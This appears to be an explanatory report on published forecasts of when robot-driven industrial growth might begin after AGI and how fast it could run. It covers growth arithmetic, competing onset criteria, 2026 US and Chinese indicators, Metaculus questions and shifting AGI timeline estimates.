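# When robot-driven industrial growth could begin and how fast it would run: the published forecasts

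## What the forecasts are about and how growth speed is measured

An industrial explosion is growth in which automated industry builds more automated industry, so that physical output compounds and the number of human workers no longer limits it. Some researchers expect this to follow artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do people's cognitive work at a competitive cost. An industrial economy's physical output now takes a few decades to double. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaking organisation Coefficient Giving, writes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly every year.

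A factory can make lathes, trucks and steel beams for building another factory, but it cannot make the people who will work there. In a 2024 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, the independent researcher Carl Shulman says that as factories and tools multiply, each has fewer workers to use it, so each new one is worth less. The host, Rob Wiblin, adds that the human population grows by only about 1% a year. A country that built equipment much faster than that would eventually have far more than its people could operate. Binder sees this limit in how the United States uses its output. Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment.

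A robot that can do a worker's job changes this, because the robot is a manufactured good. Industry can produce its own workforce along with its steel and machine tools, and can usefully put far more of its output into expansion. The speed of growth then depends on how long the whole set of machines takes to produce another set like itself.

Many factories would share the work of copying robots and other equipment, with some making parts for machines that make parts for other machines, so no single robot would have to build a copy of itself. Much of the equipment would look nothing like a person, such as the factory arms, self-driving excavators and cranes in Binder's list of robot workers. Once AGI and capable robots exist, fast growth would not require new inventions. Binder holds production methods fixed at those of 2017 and gets fast growth from copying alone.

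### Where the idea came from

John von Neumann's *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium* (1945), first read at Princeton in 1932, describes an economy in which goods are made from one another and everything beyond the necessities of life goes back into production. Von Neumann proved that such an economy has a maximum growth rate, now called the von Neumann growth rate. He assumed that labour could expand without limit, an idealisation that robots would make nearly true.

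In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), the economist Robin Hanson added machines that replace workers to a standard growth model and found that growth became about ten times faster. Shulman described the physical side of this growth in interviews in 2023 and 2024. In May 2025, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar gave the process its present name, the industrial explosion, in *The Industrial Explosion*, published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.

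Davidson and Hadshar describe three stages: people doing physical work under AI direction, then fully autonomous robot factories, and finally nanotechnology, in which very small machines build almost any structure that physics allows. A later podcast page, Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, calls the robot factories "autonomous replicators" and the nanotechnology "atomically precise manufacturing". Estimates of a yearly doubling with present-day technology are for the robot factories.

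Davidson and Hadshar also distinguish the industrial explosion from an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up the development of better AI systems. They expect the industrial explosion to begin later and run more slowly at first. Developers can run millions of copies of an AI system as soon as they have trained it, but manufacturing millions of humanoid robots would take years even after the design was perfected.

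### Rates, multipliers and doubling times

Forecasters express speed as a continuous growth rate, a yearly increase or a doubling time, and the three are easy to confuse. If output grows at a continuous rate *g* per year, it is multiplied by *e*^*gt* after *t* years, where *e* is about 2.718. The multiplier for one year is *e*^*g*, and the doubling time is 0.693 divided by *g*. At a continuous rate of 0.8 a year, for example, output doubles in a little over 10 months and reaches about 2.2 times its starting level within the year.

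| Yearly increase | Continuous rate per year | Output after one year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.030 | 1.03 times | 23 years |
| 30% | 0.262 | 1.30 times | 2.6 years |
| 41% | 0.347 | 1.41 times | 2 years |
| 100% | 0.693 | 2 times | 1 year |
| 172% | 1.00 | 2.72 times | 8.3 months |
| 300% | 1.386 | 4 times | 6 months |

The distinction between a continuous rate and a yearly increase hardly matters at 3% growth, but it does at much higher rates. "Growth of 100% a year" means a doubling every 12 months if the figure is a yearly increase, and every 8.3 months if it is a continuous rate.

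Hanson's calculation shows the arithmetic at work, and also an assumption on which fast growth can depend. In the model, the steady growth rate is

(*a* + *αh* + *γp*) / (1 − *β* − *γ*)

where *a* is the yearly improvement in general technology, *h* is population growth and *p* is the rate at which computers get cheaper. The Greek letters measure how much output depends on human labour (*α*), on computers (*γ*) and on all other capital (*β*). Hanson takes *a* as 1%, *h* as 1.5%, and a computer price that halves every two years, which makes *p* about 0.35. With labour at 0.25, computers at 0.02 and other capital at 0.5, the formula gives 4.3% a year and a doubling time of 16 years. Once machines can do the work of people, labour's 0.25 moves over to computers. The top of the fraction grows, the bottom shrinks from 0.48 to 0.23, and the rate comes out at 45%, a doubling every 18 months.

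Most of that acceleration comes from computers getting cheaper. If their price stopped falling, the same formula would give the machine economy growth of only 1% divided by 0.23, or about 4.3% a year, the rate it started from. This is because Hanson assumes diminishing returns, meaning that doubling every input, including machine workers, less than doubles output. Von Neumann assumed constant returns, where doubling the inputs doubles output, so copying alone can sustain growth without technical progress. Binder's estimate of a yearly doubling uses von Neumann's method. Hanson's and Binder's calculations give similar speeds for different reasons, so their agreement is weaker support for those speeds than it looks.

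The measured speed of growth also depends on what is counted. Davidson and Hadshar count the robots and similar machines in the world, which most recently took six years to double, or about 12% growth a year. Because there are so few robots to begin with, their number can rise very fast while total output barely changes. Fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots had been built when Davidson and Hadshar wrote. Going from 100,000 to 100 million would take ten doublings, and the early doublings would add almost nothing to world production.

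A short payback time does not guarantee a short doubling time. In a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Shulman considers a $50,000 robot that does factory work worth a few hundred thousand dollars a year, and so earns back its price within months. But that price is based on spreading the robot factory's cost over perhaps ten years of production. An industry that doubles every year has to build a new factory for each year's extra production, which Shulman reckons could raise capital costs tenfold. He still expects a doubling time under a year, because he thinks mass production, better designs and the removal of labour costs would make up the difference. That is a judgement about future costs, which the payback figure alone cannot support.

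### Physical output and GDP

Economists usually measure growth by real gross domestic product (GDP), which adds up different goods by weighting each by its price. This works well enough when prices change slowly. In an industrial explosion, the goods that multiply fastest would also fall furthest in price, so the measured growth rate would depend heavily on which year's prices the statistician used.

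The same change in output can produce very different growth rates, depending on which prices are used to value it. Suppose an economy produces $80 of services and $20 of machinery. Machinery output then rises tenfold and the price of machinery falls by 90%, while the output and price of services stay the same. At the old prices, the economy has grown from $100 to $280, an increase of 180%. At the new prices, it has grown from $82 to $100, an increase of 22%.

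The Stanford economist Philip Trammell raises a more basic objection in a podcast interview, Epoch AI's *Economics of AI*, that "real GDP is not a quantity". Trammell imagines an economy whose only consumer good is the horse. As horses multiply, any ordinary index of consumption rises without limit, but no number of horses might ever be worth as much to their owner as the varied goods of a middle-class American. Much of modern growth has come from new and better products, which is a different process from making more copies of existing ones, and a single number doesn't distinguish between the two.

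For these reasons Binder forecasts physical output and does not convert it into GDP. He argues that military power, human employment and material abundance depend on how much gets built, whatever its price in dollars. But a forecast that physical output will double every year can't be directly compared with a forecast that GDP will grow by 4% a year, because they concern different quantities and there is no agreed way to convert one into the other. Physical output is also a poor measure of living standards, since an economy growing at full speed would mostly make machinery, materials and energy.

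Measuring total physical output requires a system of weights, because tonnes of steel can't be added directly to kilowatt-hours. In von Neumann's model the choice of weights doesn't matter, because every process expands by the same factor each year. If steel, electricity and robots all double together, output has doubled under any weighting. Real economies would reach that balanced state only after some years, and until then different industries would grow at very different speeds. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* (2026) models those years and uses the output of electricity and other utilities as a proxy for the size of the economy, since almost everything needs energy. Other forecasters use different signs that growth has begun, which changes the dates they give.

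### Conditional forecasts and the sum behind a date

A conditional forecast describes what would follow if something else happened first. For example, Binder writes "Let's pretend that AGI arrived today" and works out the next few years from there, without claiming when AGI will arrive. An unconditional forecast is what its author expects to happen, after accounting for the chance that AGI comes late or never.

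The same person can consistently give a low unconditional forecast and a higher one that is conditional on advanced AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the median economist expected US GDP to grow by 2.5% a year overall and by 3.5% a year in a scenario of rapid AI progress. On average, the economists gave that scenario a 14% chance of being the closest match to the world of 2030. The 2.5% is not directly comparable to Binder's yearly doubling, because it is an unconditional forecast of GDP, while Binder's is a conditional forecast of physical growth. The 3.5% is a fairer comparison because it is also conditional, and it still implies a doubling time of 20 years. So the gap is not only about whether advanced AI will arrive, although the survey's scenario, in which AI surpasses people at many tasks, falls short of the full automation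 that Binder assumes.

Hanson's 2001 paper contains both kinds of forecast, as it presents a conditional model and cites his own earlier projection from historical trends. The projection's median estimate was that the world economy would start doubling every one to two years around 2025. Growth that year stayed at its usual pace. This counts against the projection, even allowing for the wide uncertainty Hanson attached to it, but not against the conditional model, because machines had not yet taken over most human work.

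A date for the start of robot-driven growth, called the onset, can be written as a sum:

**onset = date of the AI milestone + capability lag + build-out lag**

The milestone is usually AGI, though some forecasters count from a different threshold. The capability lag is the time from human-level AI to robots that can do most manual work in industry. The build-out lag is the time from then until there are enough robots and automated factories to change total output. As an invented example, if AGI arrived in 2032, the capability lag were two years and the build-out lag were four, the onset would be in 2038.

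People disagree about each term. Binder thinks that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, so the capability lag would be short. Davidson and Hadshar expect physical tasks to take longer to automate than cognitive ones, partly because data on them is expensive to gather. For Binder, the date of the milestone is the most uncertain term, because nobody knows whether AGI will come in 2030 or 2050. He calls a few years of slow adoption "a rounding error" by comparison.

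The growth rate is not part of the sum, so two forecasters can agree on an onset in 2038 and disagree about whether output then doubles every year or every five years. But the rate does affect the build-out lag, because a robot industry that copies itself slowly takes longer to become large enough to matter. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* gives a simplified calculation in which investors divert a fixed share of national output each year into a new automated sector. Raising that share makes total output first double somewhat sooner but doesn't change the eventual growth rate. The first doubling comes much sooner if the sector copies itself faster.

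The terms can also overlap. Companies can build robot factories before AGI exists, and people working under AI direction could raise output while capable robots are still in development. Binder starts his calculation from today's economy but expects industry to have shifted somewhat towards automation and capital goods by the time AGI permits full automation. A later milestone may therefore be followed by a shorter build-out lag, so adding one forecaster's AGI date to another's lag estimate can put the onset too late.

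## How to tell that robot-driven growth has begun

Forecasters have not agreed on what would show that an industrial explosion has started. They have proposed counting robots, measuring electricity, setting a threshold for GDP growth, and asking whether industry could run without people. These criteria can give start dates more than ten years apart for the same growth, so a forecast date means little without its criterion.

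### The competing criteria

Davidson and Hadshar measure growth by the time the world's robot stock takes to double, most recently six years. In their Forethought note, they estimate that robots able to build robots could cut this to about a year. Dating the onset requires a cut-off between those figures, such as the first doubling within two years, and a rule for which machines count. A count of everything sold as a robot would consist mostly of vacuum cleaners. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that manufacturers made about 33 million wheeled robots in 2025, most of them vacuum cleaners, and 570,000 robotic arms.

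Binder's proxy is the output of electricity and other utilities. Electricity is measured in kilowatt-hours, so figures from different decades can be compared without a price index. But electricity output would double fairly late, since the sector is already large and power stations take a lot of capital. A forecaster who uses this criterion will give a later date than one who counts robots, even if both expect the same events.

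Other criteria use GDP. In earlier work, Davidson called growth explosive if world output rose by more than 30% a year. In 2018, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, suggested testing whether growth speeds up gradually or suddenly by checking whether world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. The end of the first four-year doubling, which corresponds to average growth of 19% a year, can also serve as a date for the onset.

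A test based on output alone could date the start of robot-driven growth too early, because output could pass any of these thresholds while people still did much of the physical work. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that direction from AI could make manual workers about twice as productive and their firms about three times as productive. If enough office workers moved to manual jobs to double that workforce, physical output would rise roughly tenfold. A tenfold rise over eight years is growth of 33% a year, which is above the 30% threshold. Growth would then slow, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work.

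In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee discuss a much stricter test. Cotra asks whether AI systems could keep themselves running and growing if every human died. They would need control of mines, power plants, chip factories and the robots to operate them. Cotra and Lee disagree by decades about when AI systems will reach this point. Cotra calls it a late milestone and suggests weaker versions, such as how many people a given population of AI systems still needs and whether those people need any expertise. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people.

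Fast growth could begin before AI is fully self-sufficient. If robots did 99% of the work in every industry, the same number of people could run up to 100 times as much industry. A self-sufficient AI economy could also be small or grow slowly. Cotra's test is most useful for judging whether AI could survive without human cooperation, and is a poor guide to when output will start to grow quickly.

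### How one growth path gets several dates

An invented example shows how far apart the dates can be. Suppose automated industry starts at 0.01% of an economy's output and grows at a continuous rate of 0.8 a year, while everything else grows by 3% a year. Suppose also that electricity use grows at the same rate as total output.

| Criterion | First year in which the economy meets it |
|---|---|
| Automated industry doubles within a year | 1 |
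| Electricity output reaches twice its starting level | 11 |
| Total output grows by more than 30% in a year | 12 |
| Total output has doubled over four years | 12 |
| Total output doubles within a year | 15 |

Automated industry grows at the same speed throughout. In year 6 it has doubled more than six times, but total output is growing by only 3.6% a year. If automated industry had started at 1% of output instead, the last four dates would come five or six years sooner and the first would not change.

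Humanoid robots are at the early end of such a path. Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 in 2025 and that production was doubling every six months. If that continued, manufacturers would make about 1.4 million humanoids from 2025 through 2028. If every one of them drew 500 watts day and night, together they would use about 6 billion kilowatt-hours a year. By comparison, Chinese households used over 7 billion kilowatt-hours less in the single month of October 2026 than in October 2025, mainly because the weather was cooler. The power needed to run the robots would therefore be hard to see in national totals, and so would the power needed to make them.

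### False alarms

Denain and Rivière think the current growth in humanoids is probably anomalous, because going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than doubling an established industry, and because most buyers want them for research or marketing. Interact Analysis' *Humanoid robot production surges tenfold in 2025 but commercial deployments remain limited* puts 2025 production higher, at over 20,000 robots, but finds that only about 10% of them, or roughly 2,000, went into real-world use.

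Sales figures can also mislead. Grant-Chapman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is China Leading the Robotics Revolution?*, warn that Chinese firms can gain subsidies by overstating how many robots they buy, and that robot start-ups have reasons to overstate their sales. Some demand comes from the state. China Mobile, a state-backed telecoms company, bought $17 million worth of humanoids in 2025 from suppliers including Unitree, in which it also invests. China's output of industrial robots grew by 28% in 2025. But China imported nearly three-quarters of its robots a decade ago and now makes 57% of them itself, so some of the growth in output has replaced imports, which adds no robots to the world's factories.

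Even a huge increase in robot production could rely on an ordinary human workforce. Denain and Rivière calculate that making 10 million humanoids a year, about 600 times the 2025 figure, would take roughly 20 factories the size of Tesla's largest. About 40,000 people could build the factories and 40,000 to 120,000 could run them. Those numbers are modest for the car industry, so robot production could double repeatedly without robots building anything.

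A highly automated factory is weak evidence too. Grant-Chapman and colleagues describe a car plant in Chongqing where more than 2,000 robots and autonomous vehicles help build a car every 60 seconds, at 20% lower cost than traditional methods. An industrial explosion also needs automation in the mines, steelworks, machine-tool shops and construction sites that make the next factory possible.

### Missed signals

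Official statistics could also miss growth that had already started. Statisticians convert spending into real output using a price index called a deflator. If a new robot does twice the work of last year's model at the same price, and the index treats the two as the same product, recorded output does not change.

Robots that a company builds for its own use have no market price. National accountants often value such equipment by what it cost to make, so falling costs could hide an increase in the number built. Building robots for internal use could become common. Grant-Chapman and colleagues report that Huawei and Xiaomi are both developing humanoids to support their own factories.

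China's monthly industrial output figure also leaves out small producers, since it covers only firms with annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan, about $3 million. Ukraine's production of small piloted drones began in artisan workshops and grew to more than two million a year, according to Denain and Rivière. An index restricted to larger firms would miss the early stages of an industry that grew this way.

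Governments might keep military robot plants secret, and a plant with its own generators would take no power from the public grid. But it would still need steel, machine tools and precision gearboxes, and unusual demand for these could reveal the plant before any figures for finished robots did.

### Indicators and their latest readings

Leading indicators would change before total output does, coincident indicators would rise with it, and lagging indicators would change after it. Production of precision gearboxes is a leading indicator because a humanoid needs a gearbox at each major joint, and Denain and Rivière estimate that existing supply could support only about 500,000 humanoids a year. A larger expansion would have to begin with gearbox makers and the machine tools they use.

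The number of workers per unit of new capacity best distinguishes an industrial explosion from a boom staffed by people. The American company Agility Robotics plans to employ 500 people at RoboFab, its humanoid robot factory, with a target of 10,000 robots a year, or 50 workers for every 1,000 robots. Denain and Rivière's estimate for much larger factories works out at 4 to 12 workers for every 1,000 robots. If the figure kept falling towards zero while capacity rose, and the same happened among suppliers and builders, robots would be taking over the work of expansion.

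Cotra wants to track the whole AI supply chain in a similar way, with a map of which tasks people do and which robots do, updated as the human share shrinks. Lee would pay more attention to humanoids, including their cost and how easily owners can repair them. Lee expects specialised machines to do 95% to 99% of many jobs but still need a person for the rest, so rapid progress in robotics with few humanoids would suggest that people were still essential. Cotra would count any automation that reduced the number of people needed. Cotra's measure is better for dating the start of fast growth, because a self-driving excavator expands industry just as a humanoid does.

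The Federal Reserve's figures for September and October come from Nordqvist's *US industrial output rises 0.7% as utilities outpace factories* (2026) and EconoTimes' *U.S. Industrial Production Falls 0.4% Despite Factory Gains* (2026). The Chinese figures come from the National Energy Administration's *2026年1-10月份全社会用电量同比增长3.7%* (2026) and from National Bureau of Statistics data reported in Xinhua's *China's high-tech manufacturing powers October industrial growth* (2026). Build times are Denain and Rivière's estimates. The American monthly figures show the change from the previous month, while the Chinese figures show the change from the same month a year earlier.

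| Indicator | Timing | What would point to an industrial explosion | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-tool and gearbox orders (equipment output as a stand-in) | Leading | Repeated doublings, each within a year or two | Business equipment unchanged in September | Equipment manufacturing up 10.6% and industrial robots up 26% in October |
| Time to build a factory | Leading | A few months, and still falling | Two years or more; 6–10 months to convert a car plant | Usually 10–12 months; 6–9 at the fastest |
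| Workers per unit of new capacity | Leading | A fall towards zero as capacity grows | 50 per 1,000 humanoids a year, on RoboFab's plan | — |
| Electricity | Coincident | A doubling within about four years | Utility output up 3.5% in September, down in October | Use up 1.6% in October and 3.7% over ten months |
| Industrial production | Coincident | Growth above 2% a month, sustained | Down 0.4% in October; manufacturing up 0.3% | Up 4.8% in October and 5.3% over ten months |
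| GDP | Lagging | 30% growth in a year, or a doubling in four | Far below | Far below |

None of these readings looks like the start of an industrial explosion. An economy that doubled every year would grow by about 6% a month, and one growing by 30% a year would grow by about 2.2% a month. American industrial production rose by 0.7% in September, helped by utilities, and lost more than half of that gain in October when utilities and mining declined. Industry was using 76.4% of its capacity, and an economy expanding as fast as it could would be unlikely to leave nearly a quarter idle.

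China's figures are more mixed. Wang (2026), in *10月份中国工业机器人产量同比增长26%*, reports that output of industrial robots rose by 32.3% in the first ten months of 2026, a rate that doubles production in about two and a half years. Output of nuclear generating units rose by 96% and that of hydroelectric units by 35%. Equipment manufacturing now makes up 37.9% of industry, 1.8 percentage points more than a year earlier. Binder expects this kind of shift towards capital goods before full automation.

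Chinese electricity figures give little sign that heavy industry is expanding along with robot production. *10月居民生活用电量同比下降6.4%* (Zhou, 2026) reports that high-tech and equipment manufacturers used 6.5% more power in October than a year earlier, but manufacturing as a whole used only 1.5% more. Use in the four most energy-intensive industries fell by 0.8%, the third monthly decline in a row according to Xinhua's *Power use surges in China's EV charging, data service sectors in October* (2026). These industries supply metals, chemicals and building materials, which a country would need in enormous quantities if it were building factories at full speed. The statistics bureau also mentioned weak domestic demand. For now, robot production is growing, but the industrial economy as a whole is expanding at an ordinary pace.

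A single month of electricity data can overstate or understate industrial growth. Vehicle charging and battery swapping accounted for about half of China's increase in electricity use in October, and internet data services for nearly a fifth, so electricity use can rise without more factories. A fall in household use, equal to more than half the net increase, held the total down. Growth was also measured against an unusually hot October 2025, when total use had jumped by 10.4%. Averaged over two years, growth was 6.1% a year. Industrial electricity use over a year or longer would be a better sign of robot-driven growth than the monthly total.

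### The Epoch AI and Metaculus questions

In April 2026 Epoch AI opened a series of robotics questions with Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts. The table gives the forecasts as of 5 December for questions listed around that launch, except that the figure for Metaculus' *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer* dates from June.

| Question | Community forecast | Forecasters |
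|---|---|---|
| Will an organisation or state launch a $500 billion project to scale up robot manufacturing before 2031? | 80% | 31 |
| When will robots on sale first be able to assemble a PC without human help? | August 2030 | 19 |
| When will general-purpose robots first be able to put up a small house unaided? | August 2032 | 16 |
| What share of the world's high-precision gearbox shipments will Chinese makers have by the end of 2030? | 67.3% | 11 |
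| How many robotics companies will reach a valuation above $100 billion before 2032? | 4.5 | 15 |
| What is the most drone deliveries that will take place in one year before 2031? | 500 million | 12 |
| How many criteria for a large spread of robots in American homes will be met before 2033? | 3.8 | 18 |
| Will a military deploy at least 5,000 four-legged robots in an active conflict zone before 2031? | 50% | 85 |
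| Will Russian or Ukrainian forces deploy a million unmanned ground vehicles in one year before 2031? | 25% | 53 |

None of these questions is about when physical output will speed up, and most have few forecasters, but they still help in judging the order of events. Forecasters think a $500 billion manufacturing project is likely before 2031, but don't expect robots to build a small house unaided until 2032. If both forecasts are right, a very large investment boom would begin while construction still depended on people. The announcement of such a project would then be a poor sign that robot-driven growth had begun, though the project could shorten the build-out lag once capable robots arrived.

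The military questions differ in how much they test production. The forecast in Metaculus' *Will any national military or state-affiliated armed forces deploy at least 5,000* stood at 40% in June, down from 50% in December. Five thousand machines would be only about 6% of the four-legged robots that Denain and Rivière estimate manufacturers made in 2025, so the outcome depends mainly on whether armies find them useful. Deploying a million ground vehicles would be a much harder test of production. Ukraine alone expected to deploy about 30,000 in 2026, and growing from that to a million in 2030 would take five doublings in four years.

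## The AI milestones from which forecasts count

Readers can date a forecast that capable robots will arrive "two years after AGI" only if they know what the forecaster counts as AGI. Researchers' thresholds range from AI that replaces a company's programmers to AI that far surpasses every human expert. AI could take anywhere from months to several years to get from the lowest threshold to the highest.

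### What each milestone means

Binder counts from when AI can do every remote job, meaning any job a person could do from a computer at home. Davidson and Hadshar count from the full automation of cognitive labour. The two milestones are close, but the second also covers mental work that people do on site, such as a foreman's planning. Taken literally, it also requires businesses to have handed cognitive work over to AI, which could happen some time after AI became able to do it.

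The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from a research group called the AI Futures Project that forecasts AI progress, divides the same stretch of progress into smaller steps. It defines an Automated Coder as AI that can replace the entire coding staff of a company developing AGI. A Superhuman AI Researcher can also match the best human researchers at choosing experiments and learning from them, a skill the project calls research taste. At that point AI no longer needs human researchers to improve it.

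The next two milestones concern cognitive work in general. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI, can do almost any cognitive task at least as well as the leading human experts in it. An artificial superintelligence is better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, and its lead over them is twice their lead over the median professional.

Of the project's milestones, TED-AI comes closest to what Binder and Davidson and Hadshar have in mind, and the project treats it as AGI in its charts. It is a somewhat stricter standard than theirs, since most people in remote jobs are not among the world's top experts. The two earlier milestones are much too narrow to substitute for AGI in a forecast about robots, because an AI could replace every programmer and AI researcher and still be unable to plan a steelworks.

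Two founders of Google DeepMind use "AGI" for different levels of ability. Shane Legg's "Minimal AGI" is an AI that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. Demis Hassabis means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reports that Hassabis has proposed an "Einstein Test" for it. To pass, a system that knew only what people knew in 1911 would have to work out general relativity. Almost no human could do this, so an AI could meet Legg's standard long before it passed the Einstein Test.

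The meaning of "superintelligence" varies just as much. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) uses the word for AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field, which the AI Futures Project would call TED-AI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) uses it more broadly in *Quickly, There's No Time*, to include an AI that can automate AI research.

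### How the AI Futures Project's dates have moved

The AI Futures Project has revised its dates several times, in both directions. Its April 2025 model, built for the scenario *AI 2027*, gave median dates of 2027 to 2028 for a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger system than an Automated Coder. Its December 2025 model put full coding automation three to five years later. The project attributes most of that change to a better model of how AI speeds up AI research before coding is fully automated, and less of it to new evidence.

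The December model starts from METR's measurements of the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, measured by the time a person would need. It extends that trend to the task length at which AI could replace a coding staff. It then adjusts for limits on computing power, for AI's help with research and for the chance that each doubling of task length gets easier. With parameters chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, the median date for an Automated Coder was late 2030. Lifland moved it to mid 2032 to allow for mistakes in the model and for shortages of training data. The resulting forecast gave a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by mid 2027 and a 10% chance that it would come after 2085.

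Three months later, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought the dates forward again. Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the forecasters, moved his median from late 2029 to mid 2028, and Lifland moved his by a similar amount, to mid 2030.

The August revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), added a method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so the forecasters track the excess over 1 and assume that it doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo estimated that current uplift was 2, that the excess doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The excess would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings. That is 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028.

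The Automated Coder's forecast date depends heavily on the starting uplift, which nobody has measured well. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought selection effects had lowered those numbers. An internal survey at Anthropic averaged 4. With Kokotajlo's other two numbers unchanged, the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2029 if the starting uplift were 1.2 and in September 2027 if it were 4.

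The forecasters also ran the full model with anchors based on task length and on AI companies' revenue, and weighted the results. Kokotajlo's overall median became November 2027, Brendan Halstead's January 2029 and Lifland's January 2030. Kokotajlo gave an 80% chance that the date would fall between January 2027 and April 2030. Lifland's 80% range ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

In August the AI Futures Project clarified that its dates assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Earlier updates had left this vague, and some of the forecasters had been making different assumptions. A forecast that adds a robot lag to one of these dates rests on the same assumption, so a government-imposed pause in AI development would push the forecast date back.

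The largest revision of 2026 came on 10 November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate from METR's figures that AI itself was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's August model, the most aggressive of the three, had put the chance of that speedup by November at less than 4%.

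All the forecasters now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. Kokotajlo had previously given a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. The forecasters' simpler extrapolations put its arrival between July 2027 and mid 2028. When Lifland and colleagues kept only the runs of the full model that matched the 1.7 figure, the median was February 2027, but it moved later when they also required the runs to match a slower pace in May. They gave no new date for an Automated Coder, but a system that automates all AI research must also be able to code, so the August medians are probably out of date.

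These revisions matter for robot forecasts even if nobody learns anything new about robots. Between December 2025 and August 2026, a robot forecast counted from Kokotajlo's date for the Automated Coder would have moved forward by about two years, which is as long as some of the lags that forecasters add to such milestones.

### The latest date for each milestone

Demis Hassabis's newest forecast is that AGI will arrive in 2028 or 2029. He gave it in an interview with *The Wall Street Journal Magazine*, according to 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026). On 25 November, Shane Legg put the chance of Minimal AGI before 2028 above 50%, and provisionally at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot*.

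Patel thinks that AI will match the best human AI researchers in a couple of years, possibly in only a couple of months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. In a podcast debate that Patel hosted later that month, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027, while the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation. The debate focused on AI "more competent than any human expert", a lower bar than the AI Futures Project's definition of superintelligence.

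The forecasts by Binder and by Davidson and Hadshar are conditional and do not rely on a date for their milestones. An earlier model by Davidson originally put full cognitive automation in 2040. The AI Futures Project reports that the same model, with newer data on computing power and algorithms, gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

| Milestone | Latest date or probability | Forecaster and month |
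|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Medians of November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030 | Kokotajlo, Halstead and Lifland, August 2026 |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably in 2027 | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 |
| TED-AI | 35% to 65% before 2028, depending on the forecaster | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 |
| Superintelligence | 2027, with no exact probability | Kokotajlo, November 2026 |
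| Minimal AGI | 65% before 2028 | Legg, November 2026 |
| AGI with the full range of human abilities | 2028 or 2029, with no probability | Hassabis, October 2026 |
| AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030, with no probability | Patel, November 2026 |
| AI able to do every remote job | Undated; Binder mentions 2030 and 2050 as possibilities | Binder, 2026 |
| Full automation of cognitive labour | Undated; late 2020s or early 2030s in Davidson's updated model | AI Futures Project, December 2025 |

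The rows are hard to compare because a median, a probability before a deadline and an interview remark are different kinds of forecast. Hassabis's "2028 or 2029" could be a central guess or the earliest plausible date. Not everyone accepts the newest figures. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, though he would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028 if there is no slowdown.

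### How much time separates the milestones

The AI Futures Project's model divides the gap between an Automated Coder and superintelligence into two parts, the first of which ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher. Once AI does all the coding, researchers can set up experiments much faster, but they still need computing power to run them and good judgement, or "research taste", to choose which to run. Progress to a Superhuman AI Researcher therefore depends on how much computing power the company has, how good AI's research taste already is, and how quickly that taste improves.

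After that, AI systems improve their successors without human help. Better research taste produces better AI, which has better research taste. But new ideas also get harder to find. If taste improves fast enough to outweigh this difficulty, each doubling of ability takes less time than the last and superintelligence follows within months. If it doesn't, progress slows until the company can get more computing power. Simulations with the December model produced both outcomes.

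In December, Lifland estimated a 30% chance that superintelligence would come less than a year after an Automated Coder, and a 60% chance that it would come within three years, according to the AI Futures Project. An August change to the model lengthened the forecast gap between the two milestones somewhat, by taking into account that a company must train a new AI system before it benefits from better software.

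The November forecasts imply a short gap between the middle two milestones. If a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives during 2027 and TED-AI has a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before that year ends, the forecasters must see a good chance that only months will separate them. Patel's dates allow a longer gap, perhaps a year or two.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, questions whether TED-AI would follow so readily. People with longer timelines often argue that AI would first need data from fields outside AI research, which takes time to collect. METR's report concerns the automation of AI research, so it offers no evidence about how long collecting that data would take. Tadepalli finds this bottleneck plausible but has not studied it closely. If it exists, it would matter a great deal for robots, because running mines and factories is well outside AI research.

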